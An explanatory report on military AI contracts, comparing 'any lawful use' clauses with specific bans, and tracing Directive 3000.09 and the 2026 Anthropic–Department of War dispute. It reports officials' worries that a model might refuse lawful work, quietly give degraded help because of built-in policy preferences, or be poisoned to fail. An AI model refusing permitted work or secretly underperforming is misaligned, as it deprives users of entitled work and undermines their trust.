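# Legal-compliance clauses and specific human-control guarantees in military AI contracts

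## Military AI contracts and the 2026 dispute over their limits

When armed forces buy access to an AI model, the contract can limit how they use it in two ways. A legal-compliance clause permits any use that the law allows. The usual American wordings are "all lawful purposes" and "any lawful use". A specific guarantee bars a named use, or sets a condition on it, whether or not the law would permit it.

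Suppose an air force licenses a model to analyse video from its drones. A legal-compliance clause might read, "The Air Force may use the model for any lawful purpose." A specific guarantee might read, "The Air Force will not use the model to fire a weapon unless a person has approved that strike." If the air force later wants to connect the model to a gun that shoots down incoming drones on its own, and its lawyers conclude this is lawful, the legal-compliance clause allows it but the specific guarantee does not. A contract can contain both kinds of term.

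In February 2026, negotiations between Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, and the US Department of War ended over whether a legal-compliance clause was enough. The department wanted to be able to use the models for any lawful purpose, while Anthropic wanted exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. "Department of War" is the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, also known as the Pentagon. The Congressional Research Service (2026), which prepares analysis for Congress, describes the name as a "secondary" designation under an executive order of 5 September 2025.

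### Where a limit on use can sit

Limits on military AI can be set in the contract or elsewhere, and the main difference is who can change them afterwards.

Congress can write a human-control guarantee into a statute. A statute binds the department until Congress amends or repeals it, and the parties to a contract cannot agree to set it aside.

The Pentagon can write human-control guarantees into its own policy, which its leaders can revise without asking Congress or any vendor. A directive is a standing order to the whole department, while a memo may only signal what leaders would like to see. In 2021 the department issued a memo with six tenets of "responsible AI", including calls for oversight, verification and real-time monitoring. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, later surveyed ten officials who were building ten military AI projects.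 According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), four of them said their project's requirements did not align with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, called the document a memo and "not a department instruction". The sample was small, at ten of more than 300 projects, and some of the ten were at an early stage.

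The parties can write a limit into the contract itself, which then binds both of them until they agree to amend it or the contract ends. A contract can also adopt a limit by referring to a statute or policy. A fixed-date reference adopts the version in force on a stated date, so later changes to the statute or policy do not affect the contract. A moving reference adopts the version in force at the time of use, so the contract changes when the statute or policy does.

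The vendor can put the limit in its usage policy, the published rules on what customers may do with its models. The vendor writes these rules alone, and how far they bind a government customer depends on the contract. For example, The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* summarises a court petition in which Anthropic wrote that the department began using Claude in March 2025 under a usage policy made for government customers.

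Finally, the vendor can build the limit into the product through its safety stack, which consists of the refusals it trains into a model and the filters, classifiers and monitoring it runs around the model. These limits apply to each request as it arrives, without anyone having to invoke a clause. They may not match the contract, because a model may refuse a request that the contract permits or carry out one that it bars. Vendors also adjust refusals for particular customers. For example, Claude Gov, the version of Claude for government work, "refuses less" on sensitive or classified queries, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic forms new security council to help secure AI's place in government*.

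### Other transaction agreements

Most federal purchases follow the Federal Acquisition Regulation, which prescribes many contract clauses word for word. One clause requires a contractor to keep working while a dispute with the government is unresolved. *When Deft Hands Are Needed*, Trope's article on military AI acquisition, applies this clause to Project Maven, under which Google used machine learning to identify objects in drone footage. More than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter asking the company to cancel the work. Trope argues that if the contract fell under the ordinary rules, Google had no right to stop while a claim was pending, and stopping would probably have put it in material breach. Google finished the job and did not seek a follow-on contract.

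Congress authorised other transaction agreements so that the department could buy research and prototypes from companies that avoid ordinary procurement. These agreements are exempt from most procurement rules and do not automatically include the standard clauses, so the parties must negotiate who owns the data, how to resolve disputes, who may end the agreement and what the buyer may do with the product. A vendor can therefore ask for a specific guarantee, and the department can insist on every lawful use. The AI agreements of July 2025 were prototype agreements of this kind.

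### The law of armed conflict

When a contract permits "any lawful use" in war, much of the law in question is the law of armed conflict, also called the law of war or international humanitarian law. Three of its rules govern attacks. Distinction requires attackers to direct force only at combatants and military objectives, though civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in the fighting. Proportionality forbids an attack when the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Precautions require the attacker to do what is feasible to verify the target, to choose means and methods that reduce civilian harm, to give warning where circumstances permit, and to call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful. The fullest statement of these rules is in Additional Protocol I of 1977, which the United States signed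 but did not ratify, although it accepts versions of all three as binding. None of the rules mentions AI or expressly requires a person to approve each shot, and lawyers disagree about how much human judgment they require by implication.

### DoD Directive 3000.09

The main US policy on autonomy in weapons is DoD Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense first issued in November 2012. The latest public version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), took effect on 25 January 2023. The directive is policy, not statute, and it applies to the department's own organisations.

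Under the directive, a weapon system is autonomous if, after someone activates it, it can choose and attack targets with no further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only the individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. It may find and track possible targets, draw the operator's attention to them, rank those already selected and time the shot, as long as the operator decides what to engage.

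The boundary between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons depends on what counts as a specific target group. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts, but a model of tank does not. A missile that an operator sends against one formation is therefore semi-autonomous. A missile programmed to search an area and hit any tank of a certain model is autonomous, because the missile selects the individual tanks.

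Some autonomous systems are "operator-supervised", which means a person can step in and end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. The directive still classifies them as autonomous because they can fire without further input. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, some other weapons can operate fully autonomously but count as semi-autonomous only because doctrine and policy restrict how troops use them.

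The central requirement is that designers of both kinds of system must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The glossary does not define the phrase, but other provisions give it some content. A system must complete its engagements within a time frame and geographic area that match the commander's and operator's intentions, and if it cannot, it must stop or obtain further input. Its controls must be understandable to trained operators and include clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The people who authorise, direct or operate the system must do so with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war.

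Human control means a person's actual ability to decide on, direct or stop a use of force, and a person can exercise it at different stages of an operation. A commander who sets the area, duration and class of target before launch may have exercised the appropriate level of judgment even if nobody approves the individual strikes.

Most autonomous weapon systems need approval from senior officials at two stages. The first is before formal development, when the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the system. They check, among other things, that the design allows for human judgment, that the weapon and the plan for its use account for risks to people and objects that are not targets, that test plans exist, and that lawyers have completed a preliminary review.

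Before fielding, or putting the weapon into operational use, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment takes the place of the research under secretary. Testing must have assessed the system under realistic conditions, including an adversary's likely countermeasures, and shown that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. A monitoring regime must be in place, and the legal review must be complete.

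An approved weapon goes through both stages again if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected countermeasures change so much that the original approval no longer covers it. If the weapon relies on a frequently updated AI model, someone has to judge which updates change it that much.

**The exemptions.** Four categories do not need the senior review, although they still go through the department's ordinary approval process:

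- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which the department intends them to work autonomously;
- operator-supervised autonomous weapons that defend installations with personnel, or platforms with people on board, by engaging materiel targets (equipment, not people) in sudden or saturation attacks;
- operator-supervised autonomous weapons that engage materiel targets to defend deployed remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels;
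- autonomous weapons that apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, to materiel targets.

The anti-drone gun in the opening example would probably fall into the second category if it guarded a staffed base and an operator could stop it. It would then need no senior review, but its design would still have to meet the standard of human judgment.

In cases of urgent military need, any of the reviewing officials may ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the senior review. The waiver covers the review requirement and the detailed review criteria, but not the general design standard. A weapon that skips the review must therefore still allow appropriate levels of human judgment, although the senior officials need not have verified that it does.

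The directive does not apply to cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms, mines, unguided or manually guided munitions, or autonomous systems that are not weapon systems. The last exclusion matters for companies that sell language models, because a model that summarises intelligence and proposes targets to a staff officer is arguably not a weapon system, even if the officer accepts nearly everything it proposes. Similarly, *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says that treating the kill chain (the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it) as a weapon system in its own right would require a new definition.

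The directive does not ban autonomous weapons, although it is often thought to. Michael Horowitz, who directed the Pentagon office that handles requests for review, told reporters when the 2023 version came out that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023).

### The order to revise the directive

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which orders the secretary to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and to review it every year. The update was due by 3 September. CSIS points out that the directive had never had a fixed revision cycle.

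Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat from Arizona, objected to the pace. In a letter of 12 June, Gallego (2026) asked Secretary Pete Hegseth how the department would limit the risks of any revision that shortened testing or reduced the ability of commanders and operators to exercise judgment. He wanted answers by 26 June, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), which also said the department had disclosed little about which weapons have gone through the directive's review. The update was still pending in late July, and the department appears not to have published a new version by early December 2026. The 2023 text therefore remains the one to cite, though the department may have issued a revision without publishing it.

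That caution has some basis. In April 2026 the department approved new doctrine on how the armed forces choose targets but did not release it. Bloomberg's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, based on a copy reviewed by its reporters, quotes a passage about future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human "is always in the loop for critical operational decisions". If so, the department's practice goes further than the 2023 directive requires.

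### Chronology, July 2025 to December 2026

A supply-chain risk designation is a formal finding that a supplier endangers government systems, and it excludes the supplier from specified government work. The department designated Anthropic under two statutes, and the two cases went to different courts.

- **14 July 2025.** The department announced agreements with Google, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI, each worth up to $200 million, as Albon (2025), in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*, reported.
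- **September 2025.** By Anthropic's account, the department insisted on "all lawful uses" of Claude.
- **9 January 2026.** Hegseth ordered a policy that vendors must accept "any lawful use", according to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.
- **Late February.** Anthropic refused to give up its two exceptions. Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products. OpenAI's amended agreement, for classified networks, bears the date 27 February.
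- **4 March.** Hegseth sent Anthropic notice of the designations.
- **Late March.** A federal district court issued a preliminary injunction against the department's measures.
- **1 May.** The department announced classified-network agreements with Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, OpenAI, Reflection and SpaceX.
- **5 June.** NSPM-11 ordered agencies to terminate contracts with AI companies that wish to limit government use, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026).
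- **August.** A federal judge in California struck down one designation as a violation of Anthropic's First Amendment rights.
- **25 September.** The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, as reported in Associated Press' *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026).
- **13 October.** Anthropic asked that court to rehear the case.
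- **27 October.** Anthropic announced a discount agreement for civilian and other government customers, which left the designation in place, Business Today reported.
- **18 November.** The government opposed a rehearing, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. The petition appears to have been still pending in early December.

### Which contract texts are public

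Most of what outsiders know about the agreements' wording comes from a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* draws on more than 400 pages that the government released, many of them heavily redacted.

In the July 2025 agreements, all four companies agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". They also agreed to advise the department on its AI strategy, take part in tabletop exercises and forecast the risks of coming models. In return, the department could give them test data and briefings on missions and threats. The agreements' shared wording lists intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and "autonomous systems" as areas in which the parties would refine the models. Sophia Goodfriend, a researcher at Cambridge, told The Intercept that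 this casts doubt on the red lines that Anthropic and OpenAI later announced. The phrase "autonomous systems" is weak evidence by itself, because such systems may be unarmed and the descriptions of the deliverables that the parties added later are redacted.

| Agreement | What the public has |
|---|---|
| July 2025 agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI | Partly redacted text and amendments, released to The Intercept |
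| OpenAI's amendment of 27 February 2026 | Partly redacted text; the section headed "System Oversight" is blacked out in full |
| Google's and xAI's agreements for classified networks | The Intercept was still waiting for the documents equivalent to OpenAI's |
| Other agreements announced on 1 May 2026 | The companies' names and a general statement of purpose, with press accounts of some terms |

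OpenAI has published its own account of its agreement, and a spokesman told The Intercept that the signed text bars mass domestic surveillance, the direction of autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. Readers cannot fully check that statement because of the redactions. The release also contained two documents in which the department asked OpenAI to minimise its model's refusals. Both parties said these were drafts that the government had handed over by mistake.

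The evidence is thinner for the agreements of 1 May. An anonymous source familiar with one of them told the Associated Press that it calls for human oversight of missions in which the AI acts autonomously or semi-autonomously, and for use consistent with constitutional rights and civil liberties. The report does not name the company. Without the text, outsiders cannot tell whether "oversight" means approving each strike, monitoring the mission live with the power to intervene, or reviewing it afterwards.

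## The case for permitting every lawful use

Much of what the companies signed is redacted, but the Department of War has argued its side in public. It says that elected leaders and the officials under them should decide, within the law, how the armed forces use a tool, and that the supplier should add no conditions of its own. Emil Michael, a former Uber executive who is now under secretary for research and engineering, has made most of the public argument. He took over the department's AI work in August 2025.

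### The January 2026 memorandum

On 9 January 2026 Hegseth sent senior leaders and commanders an AI strategy. Under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", the Department of War (2026) committed itself to models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Hegseth directed the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment to "incorporate standard 'any lawful use' language into any DoW contract" for AI services within 180 days, a period that ended on 8 July.

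Hegseth did not provide text for the clause, specify which laws count or who decides whether a use is lawful, or say whether officials had to reopen existing contracts. Defense One (2026) took the phrase to mean that AI need only meet the legal standard the department applies to force in general. On that reading, a strike must satisfy the law of armed conflict whether software or a pilot selects it, and the contract adds no requirement that a person be involved.

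The rest of the memo is mostly about speed. Hegseth wanted new models in military use within 30 days of their public release and made this a main criterion for future purchases. He also created a "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly and can waive non-statutory requirements. He wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He did not define "alignment", which could mean how well a model follows its users' intentions or agreement among the department's offices.

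### The General Services Administration's draft clause

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the federal government, proposed similar wording in March 2026. The draft clause, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have given the government an irrevocable licence to use an AI system "for any lawful Government purpose" for the duration of the contract. The system could not have refused requests on the basis of the vendor's "discretionary policies", although the vendor would not have had to retrain the model. The clause would also have prevailed over any conflicting vendor terms. The law firm Baker Botts said the clause would in effect override vendors' safety policies.

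The draft still left room for a specific guarantee, because its final paragraph let the agency and the contractor revise the licence for a particular order. It also required contractors to give the government a means of human oversight and intervention, but did not oblige the government to use it.

GSA withdrew the broad licence after industry objected. According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), the June revision limits the government to the purposes and scope of work in each contract or order. The revision was a proposal, with comments due by 3 August. Under it, an agency could presumably still define its purposes broadly, but "any lawful purpose" would no longer be the default in GSA contracts.

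### Who decides how force is used

The department's central argument is about accountability. On 19 February 2026, about a week before the talks collapsed, Michael told reporters that the department would not let a company "dictate a new set of policies above and beyond what Congress has passed". Breaking Defense's *Pentagon CTO says it's ‘not democratic’ for Anthropic to limit military use* reports his view that Congress writes the laws, the president signs them and agencies decide how to implement them. He called it "not democratic" for a company to take over part of that work by adding its own rules.

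The argument holds whether or not Anthropic's limits were good. Suppose a supplier opposed American support for a particular ally and barred the use of its model to defend that ally. Voters could not remove the company's directors, and Congress would never have debated the restriction. Someone who welcomes a supplier's ban on autonomous weapons would need some principle for rejecting this one.

However, a contract term binds the department only if its officials agree to it. When they sign a specific guarantee, they use their public authority to accept a limit, and they remain free to refuse and buy elsewhere. "Dictate" is a fair word only if the department has no other supplier. That was nearly true in February. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon CTO urges Anthropic to ‘cross the Rubicon’ on military AI use* cited reporting that Claude was the only frontier language model authorised for the department's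 classified networks. The agreements of 1 May gave the department other suppliers, so the complaint about a single company's power is now much weaker.

Anthropic replied that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and that the company had never objected to a particular operation. This reply distinguishes a rule that both sides accept in advance from a supplier's case-by-case veto, which would interfere far more with command. Michael could answer that a standing ban also removes options from every later commander, but the officials who signed it would have chosen to remove them.

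The two sides also disagreed about whether a supplier may ask how the military uses its technology. DefenseScoop reported that the rift deepened after Anthropic asked about the use of its technology in the January raid that captured Nicolás Maduro, then president of Venezuela. Emelia Probasco, a senior fellow at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, saw no reason for this to upset officials. She thought a company could reasonably ask what the military wanted to do with a new and unpredictable technology, and how to help it do so safely. She would have understood the objection if Anthropic had told the department to follow the company's rules.

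Accountability also requires that voters and Congress can see what officials have decided. The department has not released its April doctrine on targeting, and the system oversight section of OpenAI's agreement is blacked out. Congressional committees may see more than the public, but the democratic argument is weaker where officials make the rules in secret.

### Limits that defence contracts already carry

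Michael has compared AI models to aircraft. In a podcast interview transcribed in *Understand Anthropic vs. Department of War* (CDR Salamander, 2026), he recalled telling Anthropic, "You don't tell me where I can fly a plane to." He meant that when the department buys a plane from Boeing or Lockheed, the department decides where to fly it.

He is right that aircraft makers do not normally choose missions, but defence suppliers do restrict what the department may do with their products. A company that develops a component at its own expense can deliver the technical drawings with "limited rights". The department may then use the drawings internally but generally needs the company's written permission to manufacture the component from them. This restriction bans a lawful purpose, but it protects the company's sales and does not limit when or against whom the department uses the component.

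Software licences commonly cap the number of users or computers and forbid reverse engineering. These terms can be a nuisance in wartime, but they also protect the vendor's revenue and intellectual property. Warranties are a weaker comparison, because a crew that runs an engine outside its rated limits breaks no promise, though the manufacturer may owe nothing if the engine fails.

Export terms come closest to a ban on a military purpose. When the United States sells arms to a foreign government, American law allows the buyer to use them only for certain purposes, such as legitimate self-defence and internal security. The buyer accepts this restriction as a condition of sale, even though it is a sovereign state with its own voters and courts. Michael could fairly reply that a legislature wrote those limits, and that he thinks legislatures should be the ones to write them.

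The comparison therefore partly supports both sides. The department routinely accepts limits on lawful uses of what it buys, so a limit does not in itself take authority away from elected officials. But it is unusual for a supplier to seek a ban on a type of military operation on ethical or safety grounds. AI vendors also often keep updating and monitoring their models after the sale, so they have more practical influence over later use than aircraft makers do. That influence gives vendors more reason to want terms and the department more reason to distrust those terms.

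### Whether the tool will work when a commander needs it

A commander who plans around an AI system needs to know that it will be available and will do what it did in training. In March, Michael said he needed "a reliable, steady partner" who would not "wig out in the middle" (WTOP News, *Pentagon’s chief tech officer says he clashed with AI company Anthropic*, 2026). He also raised the possibility that a rogue developer could "poison the model" to make it ineffective for the military (Fortune, 2026).

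A legal-compliance clause helps with one of these dangers because, if the contract bars no lawful use, the vendor cannot halt a lawful operation by citing a prohibition. This matters most when a prohibition is vague or when the vendor decides what it means. Michael has said that Anthropic's answer to a missile-defence scenario was to phone the company. By his own account, Anthropic later denied this. Whoever is right, a commander cannot rely on permission that someone else must grant during an attack.

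A clear prohibition creates less uncertainty than a lawful-use standard. If the contract requires a person to approve each strike, the commander knows this before the operation and can assign someone to do it, though the requirement may be burdensome and sometimes impossible to meet. "Lawful" can be harder to apply because rules such as proportionality require a new judgment in each case. The department prefers that uncertainty because its own commanders and lawyers resolve it.

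A legal-compliance clause also does not stop a model from refusing. GSA's drafters seem to have recognised this, since they added a separate rule against refusals. A rogue developer would probably breach the contract whichever clause it contained, so protection against sabotage has to come from security and testing.

Michael has also argued that a vendor's values can degrade a model's work without any visible refusal. On CNBC in March, he said Claude had a different "policy preference" built into it, which could leave soldiers with "ineffective weapons, ineffective body armor, ineffective protection". The Decoder's *US War Department CTO says Anthropic's AI models "pollute" the supply chain* quoted the remark but reported no case of this happening. Changing the contract's permitted uses would not fix such a problem, because it would not retrain the model.

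The January memo conflicts with the demand for predictability. If the department installs each new model within 30 days of release, commanders will repeatedly receive models whose failures nobody has had long to study. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has cited the models' unpredictability as a reason to keep them out of fully autonomous weapons for now. Commanders have as much reason to worry about a model misidentifying a target as about a model refusing to look for one.

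### Battlefield management and weapons development

On 20 November 2026, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading, Michael returned to CNBC and said the company was still a supply-chain risk. He said this was because "they don't want to do the things that we need them to do", according to Freedom Bunker's (2026) account of the interview. He complained that Anthropic's terms barred "battlefield management applications" and weapons development. He argued that the department's supply chain consists largely of weapons developers, so a model they cannot use for their work is a risk to that chain. In September, the majority on the federal appeals court in Washington had accepted a related concern, that the restrictions could compromise military operations, as Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* reported.

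The complaint has a basis in Anthropic's published rules. In February Breaking Defense quoted a prohibition on using Claude to "produce, modify, design, or illegally acquire weapons". Battlefield management appeared in a different prohibition, on tracking a person's location, emotional state or communications without consent. That wording could ban any use of Claude to manage a battle, or only its use to track people during one. A planner who wants to use Claude to schedule fuel deliveries would need to know which reading applies.

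These rules may no longer have divided Anthropic and the department when their talks ended. In late February Amodei said that, apart from its two exceptions, Anthropic accepted "98% or 99%" of the uses the department wanted, according to CBS News' *Read the full transcript of our interview with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*. But Michael said on the podcast that the contracts he inherited contained "25 pages of restrictions". Both accounts could be true if Anthropic gave up most of those restrictions during the negotiations.

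Anthropic's restrictions did not keep Claude out of the war with Iran. In March, Fortune reported that the military was still using Claude in the war, where AI was helping to identify potential targets quickly.

Michael's point is more persuasive when applied to the department's contractors. A missile manufacturer that buys Claude on ordinary commercial terms does not benefit from an exception the Pentagon negotiated. Unless Anthropic gives the manufacturer a separate exception, the ban on designing weapons covers much of its business. A legal-compliance clause in the department's contract would solve this only if it also governed Anthropic's sales to contractors.

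### Many vendors and many rulebooks

The department does not want to depend on one company. In May, Michael called reliance on a single AI partner irresponsible, according to Stocktwits' *Pentagon CTO Calls Anthropic’s Mythos A ‘National Security Moment’*. The January memo requires AI systems to be modular so that the department can replace components as quickly as commercial firms do. It also calls for giving three million civilian and military personnel access to AI models.

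If each model came with its own prohibitions, switching models could change what a unit was allowed to do. An intelligence office might build a tool on one company's model, switch to a better one a month later and find that the new vendor barred part of the work. A tool that combined several models would have to follow all their rules. Few of the three million users could be expected to know those rules.

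CDR Salamander, a blogger who served at the headquarters of the NATO-led force in Kabul, compared contract restrictions on military AI to the "national caveats" that allies placed on their troops. He described a district with 2,500 soldiers of whom only 100, all from one country, were available for combat missions, while other contingents could not leave their bases. Part of his job was planning around such rules. His example shows how much a patchwork of restrictions can hamper a force. But NATO operated with the caveats for years, presumably because restricted troops were more useful than none.

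This argument supports uniform terms, which do not have to be permissive. The department could put its own short list of barred uses in every contract, giving operators a single rulebook, much as "any lawful use" would. The burden also depends on the number and clarity of the restrictions. Operators could manage two plain prohibitions from each of eight vendors, but not 25 pages from each. The department has published no estimate of the time lost or operations missed because of vendors' restrictions, so outsiders cannot tell how serious the problem has been.

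### The restraint that law and policy already provide

Michael also argues that specific guarantees are unnecessary. In February he pointed to a "robust set of laws about surveillance" and to the department's long-standing rules on autonomy, chiefly Directive 3000.09, and said the department had "always complied". According to Defense Daily's *Pentagon CTO Confirms Work With Anthropic Is ‘Under Review’*, he also said it had no intention of using AI for mass surveillance or to employ weapons without human involvement. The department told CBS News that it had agreed in principle to both of Anthropic's restrictions.

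If the department does not intend to do these things, promising not to do them would seem to restrict it very little. But under the accountability argument, officials may object to a supplier's rule even when they agree with its content. The department may also want to remain free to do these things later. In March Michael said he needed a partner who would work with him on autonomy because "someday it'll be real", and WTOP News reported that the military was developing procedures for different levels of autonomy according to risk. Pirate Wires, which interviewed Michael, wrote that he did not deny wanting autonomous weapons. All of this is consistent with the department having no present intention to do these things, but that gives a supplier little assurance about later years.

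The main objection is that the department both writes and interprets the policy it promises to follow. It can revise the directive without asking a vendor, and President Trump has ordered a revision. In the January memo, Hegseth told officials to align all existing AI guidance with his strategy. The Barrier Removal Board's power to waive non-statutory requirements could, on its face, extend to parts of the directive, although the memo does not mention the directive, which has its own waiver procedure. A vendor whose conduct repeatedly conflicts with NSPM-11's policies also risks losing its contracts, according to Crowell & Moring.

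Michael, speaking for the department, has replied that agencies exist to implement the law. Congress cannot foresee every weapon, so officials have to write detailed rules and revise them as technology changes. A vendor also writes and interprets its own usage policy, and it answers to its owners instead of the public. If Anthropic did the interpreting instead of the department, one party would still be judging its own rules, with less public oversight.

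That is a good reason not to let a vendor's changeable usage policy govern military operations. But the reply justifies relying on statutes better than it justifies relying on department policy. The department cannot amend a statute, and courts can sometimes reject its interpretation. The directive, which contains the most explicit American standard for human judgment in the use of autonomous weapons, has no comparable outside check. The department's record with its own AI policies is also uneven, as the Government Accountability Office's small survey suggested. Neither the department nor the vendor could rewrite a specific contractual guarantee alone, so it would avoid the defect each side sees in the other's policy.

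## The case for naming uses that stay barred

Anthropic wanted specific guarantees that the Department of War would not use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or in fully autonomous weapons. A clause permitting "any lawful use" could allow both. The company accepted every other lawful use. It argued that the law still permits surveillance that a democracy should not carry out, and that current models are not reliable enough for weapons that choose and attack targets on their own.

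### The two exceptions

*Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) set out the exceptions on 26 February. In it, Amodei objected to mass domestic surveillance but supported using AI for lawful foreign intelligence and counterintelligence. A day later, Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* described the surveillance exception as covering "the mass domestic surveillance of Americans". Neither statement defines "mass". The exception presumably covers searching the movements of everyone in a city, but not searching one suspect's phone under a warrant. Lawyers could argue either way about a search for everyone who attended one protest.

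Amodei defined fully autonomous weapons as those that "take humans out of the loop entirely and automate selecting and engaging targets". This seems narrower than the definition in Directive 3000.09, which also covers operator-supervised weapons. Under Amodei's wording, a gun might still have a human in the loop if an operator watches it and can stop it. He called partly autonomous weapons, such as those used in Ukraine, vital to the defence of democracy, but did not say where partial autonomy ends. Neither he nor Anthropic mentioned missile defence in the public statements of February and March. Michael and Anthropic disagree about what the company said about it in private.

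Even with the exceptions, the military could use Claude for a lot of its work. Amodei listed intelligence analysis, modelling and simulation, operational planning and cyber operations among its existing uses. The weapons exception also seems to allow a system that proposes targets to an officer, even if the officer approves nearly all of them, because a person still makes the final choice.

### The earlier contract and the failed revision

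Amodei wrote that the two uses "have never been included in our contracts with the Department of War". That could mean that the contracts banned them, or only that they were not among the uses the contracts listed. The blogger thezvi, in *A Tale of Three Contracts*, reported that the 2025 contract expressly barred domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons without a human in the kill chain. He sympathises with Anthropic, relied partly on private sources and had not seen the contract's text. The exact wording matters because someone who confirmed a target hours before launch would be in the kill chain, even if nobody approved the shot itself.

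By his account, the contract had no clause permitting all lawful use. Claude Gov could refuse requests, separate classifiers could block or flag them, and Anthropic engineers who worked with the department could monitor queries. He did not know whether the contract gave Anthropic a right to these arrangements or the department simply allowed them. If the department only allowed them, it could withdraw its permission without breaching the contract.

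The department then asked to revise the terms. It offered to promise human oversight and the ability to override or disable the system, but wanted to add the words "as appropriate". Anthropic's lawyers thought those words would give the department a way out of the promise, since it would decide when an override was appropriate. There can be a sound military reason to leave out an override, because an enemy might use it. But with the added words, the promise would bind the department only when it thought an override was a good idea.

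According to thezvi, the two sides had probably found acceptable wording on weapons before the talks failed. He reported that Anthropic, as a late concession, offered to allow surveillance work under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), the main statute on intelligence wiretaps. In return, it asked for an assurance that Claude would not have to analyse large amounts of public and third-party data about Americans. The department insisted on that analysis. If this account is right, the last dispute was over analysing data that the government can already obtain lawfully, and a legal-compliance clause would have settled it in the department's favour.

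### Surveillance that the law already allows

Amodei's example was the detailed commercial records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations that the government can buy without a warrant. Each record may reveal little, but a capable model could combine millions of them into a picture of any person's life. He said such surveillance is legal only because the law has not caught up with AI.

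In 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency told Senator Ron Wyden that its analysts had used purchased phone-location records about Americans in five investigations over the previous two and a half years, without seeking warrants. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic’s Founders Slipped A Chilling Warning Into Their IPO Letter* (2026) recounts this alongside an argument by Alex Randall, a former adviser to Britain's Ministry of Defence. Randall writes that surveillance used to be limited by the number of people a state could pay to read its files. The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, kept files on a third of the population but never had enough officers to read them. AI could remove that limit without any change in the law, so the same legal permission would allow far more surveillance.

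This is the strongest part of Anthropic's case because it explains why a company that accepts the law might still want a term that goes beyond it. An administration official complained in 2025 that Anthropic's surveillance ban "makes a moral judgment" about how law enforcement works, according to the technology site KnowTechie. The official was right, but any specific guarantee involves a judgment that some lawful use is unacceptable. OpenAI's rule at the time restricted only "unauthorized monitoring", so it did not restrict authorised monitoring, however intrusive.

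Naming a use does not help much if the key word takes its meaning from a statute. Brad Carson, a former congressman and under secretary of the Army, showed this by looking for gaps in OpenAI's revised wording as a hostile Pentagon lawyer might. The revision barred domestic "surveillance" and referred to FISA. In the lawyer's role, Carson argued that FISA uses the word for intercepting communications, so searching purchased location records is not surveillance. He still thought the wording was an improvement if the department applied it in good faith. Anthropic could have avoided the problem by describing the act itself, for example, "The department will not use the model to combine purchased records about Americans whom it is not individually investigating."

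### Reliability and oversight

One of Amodei's two reasons for barring fully autonomous weapons was that frontier models are "simply not reliable enough" to power them. He had offered to work with the department on research to improve reliability, but said the department had not accepted. This reason would no longer apply if the models improved enough.

His other reason was that such weapons need oversight and "proper guardrails, which don't exist today". Without oversight, he wrote, they cannot be relied on to show the critical judgment of professional troops. He did not describe the guardrails, but they would presumably include someone to monitor the weapon, a way to stop it and rules about who answers for its mistakes. A better model would not supply these safeguards. A fleet of drones might identify people more accurately than any pilot, but if an officer sent it to kill protesters, that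 accuracy would make the crime easier, and there would be no pilots to refuse the order.

Oversight could therefore still be needed after models become reliable, but Amodei did not present that need as permanent. He wrote that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense". Anthropic's statement of 27 February cited only reliability, so a reader of that statement alone might expect the ban to end once models passed some test. The department could reasonably have asked the company which position it held.

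Anthropic defended the surveillance exception on different grounds, calling mass domestic surveillance of Americans a violation of fundamental rights. More capable models would make such surveillance worse, so better engineering would not make the exception unnecessary, though a new statute might.

### How far the evidence supports the reliability claim

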